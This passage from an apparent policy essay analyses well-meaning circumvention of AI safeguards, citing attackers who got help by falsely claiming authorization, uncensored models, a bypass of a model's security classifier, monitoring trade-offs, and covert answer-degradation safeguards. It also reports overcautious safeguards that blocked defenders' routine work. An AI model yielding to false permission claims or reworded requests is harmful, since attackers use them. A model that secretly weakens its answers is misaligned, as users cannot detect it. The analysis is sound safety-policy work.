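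A claim of permission may also work better for computer security than for other dangerous subjects. Professional testers ask models to attack systems every day, so a model that refused all such requests would be useless to them. This may not hold for biology, where Weidener and colleagues found that changing the standing instructions to Anthropic's models made little difference to how often they refused protein-design tasks. A poisoner who claims to be a scientist might therefore fail to persuade those models, and have more use for someone else's jailbreak than the hackers in the Talos logs had.

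### The same words from honest and dishonest users

The Talos logs can be read as evidence that benign circumventers did little to help attackers. If attackers succeed by claiming to have permission, they did not learn a secret method from anyone, and shutting down every jailbreak forum would hardly have slowed them.

A less comfortable reading is that developers have good reason to train models to take account of honest explanations like the nurse's, but that training also helps attackers who give the same explanation falsely.

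Both readings fit the evidence. Together they suggest that attackers gain more from how models treat honest clarifications than from the tricks of people who circumvent safeguards for fun, but the nurse would be worse off if models stopped accepting hers.

Benign circumvention matters more when well-meaning people lie to do it. A security tester who says she has permission when she only expects to get it makes such claims a little less reliable. If many testers do the same, a developer who checks a sample of claims will find many false ones from people who never meant to attack anyone. The developer then has to either tolerate false claims or demand proof even from honest testers.

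Even with the logs, Talos could not always tell users who meant well from those who meant harm. One user was apparently a legitimate researcher working for a programme that pays people to report security flaws. His instructions listed the systems he was and was not allowed to test, and the model helped him document more than 40 findings. Others said they were looking for flaws to report, but they gave vague instructions and pressed the model to go further whenever it hesitated, and one of them asked it to plant a backdoor.

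Some models did ask for proof, and when one user wanted to test a company's systems, the model requested a link to the company's reward programme or a written agreement. But the checks were inconsistent. In a Brazilian operator's logs, the model refused to run one exploit against a live website without written authorization, yet on other occasions it attacked passwords after being told "it's my own site". Asked in IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* whether attackers would always find a way to get models to help them, Nick Biasini of Talos said it was "really tough, honestly, to see a path forward".

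### Misuse that companies have caught

AI companies have much larger collections of prompts than Talos does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and attempts to misuse biology. ABC News mentions one in which users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with the help of an Anthropic model.

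According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the misuse involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its more capable Fable and Mythos-class models appeared in only one case, which concerned distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Stricter safeguards on Fable may have kept attackers away, but attackers also had less than three months to misuse Fable 5 between its launch in June 2026 and the end of the reporting period, and they may have stayed with older models that already did what they needed.

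Hussain describes a similar case at OpenAI, which in February 2025 banned accounts that it linked to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to debug software meant to find calls for human rights demonstrations on social media and report them to the Chinese authorities. Debugging is a common request, so a user who doesn't say what the software is for may not need a jailbreak.

In another case, The Next Web recounts from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade made the model more capable. Experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. Some of these users may have been dangerous and others were probably only curious, but OpenAI could see only what they had typed.

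Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they usually can't tell where a banned user learned what to type. Their reports therefore show that people misuse the models, but provide little evidence of how many depended on a method found by a harmless user.

### Models with their refusals removed

Someone who can't persuade one model can switch to another that doesn't refuse. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model without going through the developer. People can also alter these open-weight models so that they stop refusing, and many publish the altered versions. This is not circumvention as defined earlier, because it removes the safeguard instead of getting around it. Its effect also lasts much longer, since the developer cannot repair a copy on somebody else's computer.

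Many makers of these "uncensored" models are hobbyists with aims like the novelist's. Eric Hartford, a programmer who released several early ones, defended them in a 2023 blog post, *Uncensored Models*. He argued that refusals get in the way of legitimate work such as writing a novel with evil characters, that the values trained into most models are those of one culture, and that his computer should do what he wants. He also thought people should be able to start with a model without refusals and add the restrictions that suit them. Other makers build their models for security professionals, who need a model that will discuss how attacks work.

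There is little documented evidence of criminal use. Talos describes a Spanish-speaking hacker who was looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. His first model resisted, and he spent a long time trying to persuade it. He then switched to an uncensored model, which complied. In at least one case, his AI agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

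If hobbyists made the second model, that hacker is a clear example of well-meaning people's work reaching a criminal. Talos calls the model only "uncensored", so somebody could have built it for criminals. The hacker also seems to have been unusual, since Axios reported that most of the hackers in the logs used closed models. Perhaps the closed models were better, and telling them a short lie was easier than setting up one's own model.

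Criminal use of uncensored models is probably more common than the published cases suggest. OpenAI has a record of ChatGPT conversations and can ban an account for misuse, but no company has a record when somebody misuses a model on his own computer. Talos learned of this case only because the hacker had exposed his files.

### What happens after a withdrawal

Nobody seems to have measured how an uncensored model or a jailbreak spreads after its maker has second thoughts. The closest available measurement concerns ARTEX, a free program that uses an AI model to test computer systems for weaknesses. As with an uncensored model, its author published it openly and then could not take it back, though ARTEX is not a jailbreak.

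The program ARTEX appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026. By August attackers were using it, according to an FBI alert reproduced in Little Apple Post's *FBI warning* (2026). In one campaign they took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer acknowledged on October 8 that malicious actors had abused the program. He denied responsibility for their crimes and eventually removed it. By then other people had copies and modified versions, and a commercial edition existed.

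Removing the original program from GitHub did not stop its spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites an internet search that found 8,427 ARTEX control panels between June 1 and November 24. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared in the seven weeks after the program left GitHub.

The withdrawal probably did not cause this growth, though the publicity around it may have helped. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security teams, some of whom presumably installed ARTEX because they had read about the attacks. The count also misses any installation hidden behind a firewall. Still, there is little sign in these numbers that the withdrawal worked. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) describes a similar case. The security company ThreatBook discontinued the free version of its AI testing tool after attackers abused it, but independent copies stayed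 online.

Someone who posts a jailbreak for a closed model can't recall it, just as ARTEX's developer couldn't recall his program. But with a jailbreak, the company that runs the model can make every copy useless at once by improving the safeguard.

### A worked example of spread

Invented numbers can help show what determines the damage from a shared jailbreak. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could, and 600 of them have other ways to get what they want, such as lying convincingly or using an uncensored model. If 20% of the remaining 400 come across the shared method, it reaches 80 people.

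If the method works for two weeks before the developer repairs the safeguard, those 80 people have it for about 3 person-years in total (80 × 2/52). If the developer never repairs it, they have it for 80 person-years in the first year alone. In general, if *N* is the number of would-be misusers, *a* the share with other means, *s* the share of the rest who come across the method, and *t* the part of the year for which it works, then

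added exposure = *N*(1 − *a*)*st*.

The table shows the result, in person-years over one year, under three assumptions about the misusers. The middle column uses 240 days, which is how long the oldest of Shen and colleagues' five most effective prompts had been online.

| | Works for 2 weeks | Works for 240 days | Never repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 have other means; 20% of the rest find the method (80 people) | 3 | 53 | 80 |
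| 900 have other means; 20% of the rest find it (20 people) | 0.8 | 13 | 20 |
| 600 have other means; all the rest find it (400 people) | 15 | 263 | 400 |

Compared with the two-week case, a longer repair time can raise exposure the most. Exposure rises 26-fold if the developer never repairs the safeguard, fivefold if everyone who needs the method finds it, and two and a half times if nobody has other means. The share of misusers with other means can lower exposure the most. If all 1,000 already have another way, the shared method adds nothing, however long it works.

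The formula assumes that all 80 people find the method on the day someone posts it. If they find it at an even rate over the year, only about three find it during the two weeks it works, and those three can use it for an average of one week each. The total falls from 3 person-years to about 0.06, compared with 40 if the developer never repairs the safeguard. Quick repair then helps even more than the table shows.

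Quick repair helps less when communities keep producing new methods. If a new jailbreak appears every time the developer blocks the last one, people who mean harm can follow the forum and have a working method all year, even if no single jailbreak lasts more than two weeks. The value of quick repair therefore depends on how much of the time at least one shared method works, which Shen and colleagues' figure for one prompt does not measure.

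Person-years are also a better measure for some crimes than for others. A fraudster who uses a model every day loses a great deal when his method stops working. Someone who wants instructions for one attack may need only an afternoon, and keeps the instructions even if the safeguard is repaired the next day. For that kind of misuse, it is better to count the people who found the method before the repair.

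Researchers have come closer to measuring *t* than the other three quantities, but the best figure dates from 2023. Published prompts failed in the GAO tests, which suggests that developers now patch well-known jailbreaks, but the tests do not show how many days this takes.

Several findings suggest that *a*, the share with other means, is high. Most of the attackers in the Talos logs needed only a simple claim. Hussain found that ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plainly worded requests about surveillance, without a jailbreak, though some of those requests could have come from someone doing ordinary technical work. Cisco tested 15 models by steering conversations around their restrictions, and according to The Next Web its success rates ranged from 8% to 88%. A person whom one model refuses may therefore do better with another. These findings are not enough to estimate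 *a*, which is probably lower for biological weapons than for fraud.

Nobody appears to have measured *N* or *s*. A developer could begin to estimate *s* by comparing the prompts of users it has banned for serious misuse with jailbreaks that were already public when the prompts were written. Close matches in wording would suggest copying. The comparison would miss anyone who reworded an idea from a forum, so it would give a minimum estimate.

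## What does benign circumvention do to the safeguards and their monitoring?

A quick repair to a safeguard limits the damage from a shared jailbreak, but it may also block people who never used the jailbreak. Harmless requests often resemble the ones that exploit a weakness, and a classifier that can't distinguish between them will block both. Some of the newly blocked people may then look for a way around the safeguard.

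### How one bypass can lead to another

Suppose a hobbyist finds a wording that gets past a filter meant to block help with computer attacks. The developer retrains the filter to block that wording and others like it. Programmers use similar words for ordinary maintenance, so the filter now blocks some of their requests too. A few look for ways around it, and one finds a new wording that works, which the developer then has to block as well.

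Whether this loop grows or dies out depends on how many new bypasses each repair provokes. If a repair blocks *b* more harmless users, a share *e* of them try to get round it, and a share *f* of those find a method the developer has not seen, then

new bypasses per repair = *bef*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each repair blocks 10,000 more users, 5% of them try to get round it, and one in 1,000 of those finds a new bypass. Each repair then leads to half a bypass on average, so the first bypass leads to two repairs in all (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If one in 250 finds a new bypass, each repair leads to two bypasses, and the number doubles every round. A precise repair lowers the number of additional users blocked (*b*). A good fallback probably lowers the share who try to get round the block (*e*), because someone who gets a decent answer from the older model has less reason to keep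 trying.

Nobody appears to have published these quantities for a real safeguard. Attackers and paid testers also find bypasses, so a filter growing stricter over time doesn't prove that harmless users caused the change.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented case of a bypass followed by a wider block is Claude Fable 5. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. The company considered the model better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Mythos 5, with its computer security safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organizations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to the public with a safety margin that Anthropic called "much larger than in any prior launch". Anthropic also sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8.

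Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, describes a two-stage screen for computer attacks. A probe checks the model's internal activity across all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model. The two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

These safeguards did well against harmful requests. According to Anthropic, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a programme that paid for discoveries without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

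The safeguards handled harmless requests much worse than harmful ones. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that security workers could not get the model to do basic defensive tasks, and that its guardrails became "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day". According to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

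*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the coding test ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic's average fallback rate of under 5% of sessions was therefore a poor guide to what some technical users would experience.

### Amazon's bypass and the export controls

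Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past one of these blocks. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems in a set of programs with known weaknesses. The researchers then asked for related help that required finding the weaknesses, and the model complied. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

It is unclear whether researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 on their own initiative or at the government's request. Nothing suggests that they meant to attack anyone, so this was benign circumvention.

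Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, and that at least five other companies had called by the next morning. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

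*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) contains conflicting accounts from the administration and Anthropic of the hours before the order. An official told Axios that the administration had talked with Anthropic for hours early on Friday and failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to withdraw the model, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter.

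At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day the order arrived, that the weaknesses in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. When it later tested this claim, many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one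 exploit demonstration.

Outside experts mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks some restrictions on exporting AI models may be justified, told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards, and that the administration's approach had been the opposite.

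The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the bypass exposed, though much of it comes from Anthropic or from someone it chose to consult. Kessler named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that assesses such risks. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's original and revised safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

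Officials may instead have worried that if Amazon could get past one block in two days, somebody else might get past a more important one. That fear is reasonable, but a bypass of the safety margin is weak evidence for it. The same method may fail on a request for a complete attack, because a classifier can recognize such a request more easily.

A safety margin makes many jailbreaks harmless, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only routine material. But the margin also blocks harmless requests, and anyone who uses a trick to get one answered can report it as a jailbreak. If governments suspend models over bypasses like this one, a wider margin could give them more occasions to do so, even as it keeps attackers further from anything dangerous.

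### Fable 5 returns with a stricter classifier

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The department had set conditions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

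Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging. On a software engineering test published by Mercor, a company that tests AI models, Fable 5 solved 54.8% of the tasks after its return, about 10 percentage points fewer than in June. Mercor attributed the drop to the new classifier. Opus 4.8, the older model that answers the blocked requests, scored 45.3%, so Fable 5's lead over it fell from about 20 points to 9.5. Scores on Mercor's tests of other professional work hardly changed. These results come from one company's test, and its tasks may trigger the classifier more often than ordinary programming does.

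Moussouris had argued that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune). Anthropic blocked the method, but she seems to have been right that doing so would make the model less useful to defenders. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the classifier recognizes the request and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. Fable 5 can still find the weaknesses in Amazon's report if a request gets past the classifier.

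The episode shows most of the loop. Someone found a bypass, the developer widened the block, and the wider block stopped more harmless work. Users also complained, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes reports of blocked biology questions and more restricted coding in the days after the return. But complaints aren't evidence of evasion, and there appears to be no published evidence that more people tried to get round the new filter. Anthropic could check by comparing the rate of attempts before June 12 with the rate after July 1. It would have to allow for changes in who used the model, because it also changed how much Fable 5 usage its subscriptions included.

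The block also narrowed at times. In August, Anthropic revised its biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Claude Opus 5, already released by then, has computer security safeguards that trigger less often than Fable 5's, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Commercial pressure works against strict filters because customers who cannot get their work done can take it elsewhere.

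The government's involvement also makes this case an unusual test of the loop. Anthropic at first defended its safeguards and called the bypass minor. It had planned to reduce false positives after the launch, and without the order it might have left this gap open or closed it more slowly. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. A developer that fears losing nearly three weeks of sales has a reason to block borderline requests it would otherwise allow. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a scale of jailbreak severity, which might reduce that pressure.

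### Learning from collected jailbreaks

Developers can repair a safeguard without blocking many more harmless requests. They can train the model on jailbreaks that users have tried, and if they include enough harmless examples, the model may learn to tell the two apart.

In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched two large public collections of real chatbot conversations and picked out about 16,850 prompts in which users seemed to be trying to get harmful answers indirectly. With help from GPT-4, they sorted the tactics in these prompts into 5,688 distinct groups, far more than they found in existing collections of jailbreaks. They then had a language model combine the tactics into new jailbreaks and write harmless prompts that only looked like jailbreaks.

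The researchers trained versions of Llama 2, a small open model, on different mixtures of this material, then tested them on 2,000 harmful jailbreaks and 250 harmless look-alikes, all held out from training.

| Safety examples added to the training | Harmful jailbreaks that worked | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Harmful only | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Harmful and harmless | 1.7% | 1.6% |

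The model trained only on harmful examples blocked almost every attack, but it also refused 136 of the 250 harmless prompts. It seems to have learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. When the training also included harmless examples, the model refused only four of those prompts but let slightly more attacks through.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers generated the test prompts the same way as the training examples. In a separate set of published jailbreaks, 14.0% worked against the model trained on both kinds, compared with 66.0% before the safety training. Jiang and colleagues also did not know why users had written the original prompts. They selected the prompts for harmful content, so the collection probably includes some from people who were playing and some from people who wanted the answers.

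Anthropic trained Fable 5's computer security classifiers in a similar way. It started with exchanges that broke its rules, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and repeatedly added new attacks written by automated systems. If machines can invent enough attacks, developers will depend less on those users discover. For now, outsiders still seem to help, since Amazon's researchers reported a gap that Anthropic had not closed despite thousands of hours of testing. But much of that testing was for universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic had expected people to find narrow ones.

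The contrast between Jiang and colleagues' models suggests one explanation for the false positives in July. Anthropic had less than three weeks, with its best models switched off, to convince the government that it had blocked one method. It may not have had time to collect enough harmless coding requests that resembled that method. This is a guess, but it fits what happened with biology, where Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to allow for benign uses, retrained it, and got far fewer fallbacks.

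A developer can train only against bypasses it knows about. If a user finds one and uses it for work without reporting it, it may keep working for anyone else who finds it. Anthropic opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned.

### Hidden and visible safeguards

Developers can also make safeguards stricter just because they expect people to try to get past them. Anthropic gave a clear account of this in June, when it reversed a decision about Fable 5.

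The original system card described a safeguard against using Fable 5 to help build rival frontier models. Anthropic said it was worried that other developers might create dangerous systems without matching safeguards. When the system detected such a request, it would make Fable 5 less effective, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, without notifying the user or falling back to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original text, in which Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

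Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage", and Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". By June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic had apologized and promised that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests about computer security and biology did.

Anthropic said it chose a hidden safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes time to get right (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). It added that a hidden safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, with very few false positives.

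With a visible safeguard, the user knows at once whether each attempt has worked, because a notice appears whenever he is blocked. If one rewording in 20 gets past the safeguard, a patient user needs about 20 tries on average. To stop him, the developer also has to block many similar wordings, including some that harmless users choose. If the safeguard is hidden, he gets an answer every time and may not realize that the answers are worse than they should be. He may stop at the first one, so the developer doesn't have to block similar wordings.

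If this reasoning is right, anyone who probes a filter gives its developer a reason to make it broader. Benign circumvention adds to that pressure, but well-meaning users are only some of the people who probe. Anthropic's argument here concerned rival developers with money and expertise, and Anthropic would still need a robust filter against them even if every hobbyist stopped probing.

Hidden safeguards also do harm that a count of false positives leaves out. A programmer who sees a notice can explain his purpose, rephrase his question or use another model. If the system has secretly weakened his answer, he may build on bad advice or conclude that his idea was wrong. He can't report a mistake he doesn't know about, so only Anthropic could check its claim that there would be very few false positives.

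Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises a broader objection. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should make clear when it is not helping fully, but a system built around the model could make it hide this. A company could use the same technique, by choice or under government pressure, to alter answers for one political group, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Forethought wants companies to promise not to make undisclosed changes of this kind.

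Anthropic told Goldman that the reversal might also mean more false positives for users while the company refined the classifiers. It does not seem to have published how many more there were for this safeguard, so nobody outside the company can say how much narrower the hidden version was.

### When evasion is too common to be a warning

Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to get past its classifiers and relies on monitoring to catch the people who use them. Attempts to bypass a safeguard help that monitoring identify harmful users only if harmless users rarely make such attempts.

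The following numbers are invented. A service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers, and every attacker tries to evade the safeguards.

| Share of the other users who evade | Harmless evaders | Attackers as a share of all evaders | Evaders to review per attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% | 11 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1% | 101 |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 0.2% | 501 |

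The number of attackers and their behaviour are the same in every row, and only the habits of harmless users change. At the lowest rate, a small team could look at every evader. At the highest, it would have to review more than 50,000 accounts to find 100 attackers, and its reviewers might become inattentive after hundreds of innocent ones, as nurses do when they hear too many false alarms.

A rate of 5% is not obviously too high. In the British survey, 28% of regular chatbot users had at some point tried to get an output that a chatbot had refused. Some of them may only have explained themselves truthfully, but software that scans for evasion may not distinguish them from the rest, which would add their accounts to those needing review.

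Even in the worst case, evasion gives a developer some information. A random user has a one in 10,000 chance of being an attacker, while a user who evades has about a one in 500 chance. The developer can therefore combine evasion with other signs. Suppose that 80% of attackers, but only 1% of harmless evaders, also ask repeatedly about breaking into a particular company's systems. If 5% of harmless users evade, flagging everyone who shows both signs catches 80 attackers and about 500 harmless users, so about 14% of those flagged are attackers. If only 0.1% evade, it catches the same 80 attackers but only about 10 harmless users, so 89% are attackers. The second sign makes attackers much easier to find, but reviewers still have to rule out far more harmless users when evasion is common.

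A user's requests over time are probably the most useful additional evidence. In the logs Talos collected, the model objected to one user's "test" software only when later messages showed that the software controlled other people's televisions. A filter that judges one message at a time would miss this. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar or greater ability for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It also uses these records to find new jailbreaks and identify false positives.

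Keeping records also creates friction. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy carried "real costs for us with customers", some of whom handle confidential material. Opus 5 does not have the requirement, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* counts among the model's attractions. Customers who object to the records can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no developer can monitor them.

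The arithmetic above also assumes that every attacker uses a jailbreak, which makes monitoring look more effective than it is. Most of the hackers in the Talos logs claimed to have permission, so a system that searched for known jailbreaks would have missed them even if no harmless user had tried one.

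## Can workarounds show developers and regulators which rules to change?

The records a developer searches to find attackers also show where its safeguards hinder harmless work. If thousands of people work around a rule to get the same harmless thing, the rule may be wrong. It is less obvious whether a developer or regulator should change the rule on that evidence.

### What a workaround can reveal

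A workaround shows where a rule conflicts with a legitimate need. People who write rules cannot foresee every such conflict. In hospitals, managers could learn about damaged wristbands from the reasons staff gave in the override logs.

A workaround also takes effort, so it is better evidence of a need than a survey answer, which takes little. Suppose 40% of the users a filter blocks on one topic reword their request and try again, but only 2% do so on another. The first block probably stops people from doing something that matters to them, while the second may hardly bother anyone. A developer who recorded these rates could use them to decide which block to review first.

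### What it cannot reveal

A workaround shows that someone wants what a rule blocks, but it isn't evidence that allowing it is safe, because a poisoner will also reword a refused request and try again.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to stop blocking a certain kind of request. The change would let through *L* harmless requests, each worth *v* to the person who sends it, and *M* harmful ones, each of which adds an expected harm *d*. The change is worthwhile if

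*Lv* > *Md*.

The developer can learn something about *L* and a little about *v* by counting workarounds, but nothing about *M* or *d*. If there are 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, the developer should allow them all as long as a harmful request does less than 10,000 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. That condition is probably met for questions about picking locks but not for questions about making a virus spread faster, even if the same number of people work around each block.

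Workarounds are also a poor guide to how many people a rule affects, because the people with the most time, skill and followers post and complain the most. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 programmers and 10,000 patients asking about their blood tests. If 30% of the programmers and 1% of the patients complain or post a workaround, the developer hears from 300 programmers and 100 patients. It may well help the programmers first, although the filter blocks ten times as many patients.

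Attackers can also pretend to be frustrated professionals. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous biological work look like ordinary research. If a developer loosened a rule whenever enough self-described biologists asked, an attacker could get it loosened by asking from many accounts. The hackers in the Talos logs were already getting help by claiming to be authorized testers.

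These are objections to treating a workaround as proof that a rule is wrong. They apply much less to treating it as a reason to examine the rule, because the developer can then estimate *M* and *d* in other ways.

### Why people rarely report what they work around

A workaround is useless as evidence if nobody who could change the rule hears about it. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) examines how often that happens, using 239 hours of observations of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. Of the 194 failures observed, 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medicines for a whole shift, and 166 were problems that stopped a nurse from doing a task, such as missing supplies or broken equipment.

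In 93% of the problems, the nurse found a way to carry on and did nothing more. One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, including several sets for her colleagues, which left that unit short. Whoever had sent too little linen did not learn of the shortage.

The nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per shift to such failures and had little time left to trace the causes. Most problems arose when another department failed to pass on information or materials, so the people who could fix them worked elsewhere. Seven of the nine nurses who discussed the subject felt gratified when they got round an obstacle by themselves. Many also thought their managers expected them to cope, and some had stopped making suggestions because nobody acted on them.

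One nurse did speak up, after a new colleague left a child on a specialized intensive-care bed that the other unit needed back. She called that unit's manager and began, "I don't want to get anyone in trouble". Tucker and Edmondson argue that a hospital's ideal employee is a "noisy complainer" like her, who deals with the problem and also tells the people responsible for it.

The 93% figure may be somewhat too high, because nurses could have mentioned problems after the observer left. A third of the observation also took place at one small hospital. But if well-regarded hospitals learned about so few of their problems, a manager who hears no complaints should not conclude that a rule is working.

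Like the nurse with the linen, a novelist who gets his scene by rewording a refused request may be pleased with himself and has no reason to write to the developer. The developer has a transcript, whereas the hospital had no comparable record. But if the novelist disguised the subject well, his request looks like any other that the filter allowed, just as scanning a copied barcode looks like a proper scan.

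### Protecting people who report their own mistakes

People also keep quiet because they fear punishment, a problem American aviation has dealt with for half a century. On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

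In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting scheme and promised leniency to people who used it. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over handling the reports, and it still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts can call the reporter with questions before they remove identifying details and add the report to a public database.

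The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will still waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person meets a few other conditions.

Pilots, controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports. This is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes when doing so has little downside for them and may protect them. The reports don't show how common any mistake is, because people choose what to report. It is also hard to tell how many accidents the scheme has prevented, since flying became safer for many reasons over the same decades.

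The waiver would do little for most people who use workarounds, because they break the rule on purpose. The pilots at Bedford, who habitually skipped their control checks, could not have qualified for it. A developer that copied the scheme exactly would protect a user who stumbled on a jailbreak but not a biologist who looked for one because a filter kept blocking her work, even though her report would probably be more useful.

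### Asking permission to break a digital lock

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc, even if what they want to do with the work is lawful. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from this ban on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office.

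According to the Federal Register (2024), petitioners must show that the ban will "more likely than not" hinder lawful uses over the next three years. The U.S. Copyright Office explained when it opened the current round that the Librarian must also consider other factors, including how breaking the locks would affect the market for the works. The need for an exemption and the harm it might do are thus separate questions.

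A copyright exemption covers only the act of breaking a digital lock. The Librarian of Congress has no authority to let anyone supply others with tools for doing it, according to the Federal Register (2021). An exemption may therefore be of little use to people who lack the skill to break the lock themselves. The equivalent for AI would be to tolerate a novelist who disguises one request to get past a safeguard, but not one who posts his method.

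The best-known exemption is for phone jailbreaking, which means altering a phone's software to run apps the manufacturer has not approved. AI jailbreaks took their name from this practice. Many iPhone owners were already jailbreaking their phones when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for an exemption. Apple objected, warning, among other things, that people could use altered phones to disable mobile phone towers. The Librarian granted the exemption in July 2010, after the Register concluded that altering a phone only to run other lawful programs was probably fair use, which American law allows without the copyright owner's permission. She also thought Apple's objections had more to do with its business model than its copyright. The popularity of jailbreaking helped bring the question to her, but her answer depended on whether the practice harmed what copyright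 law protects.

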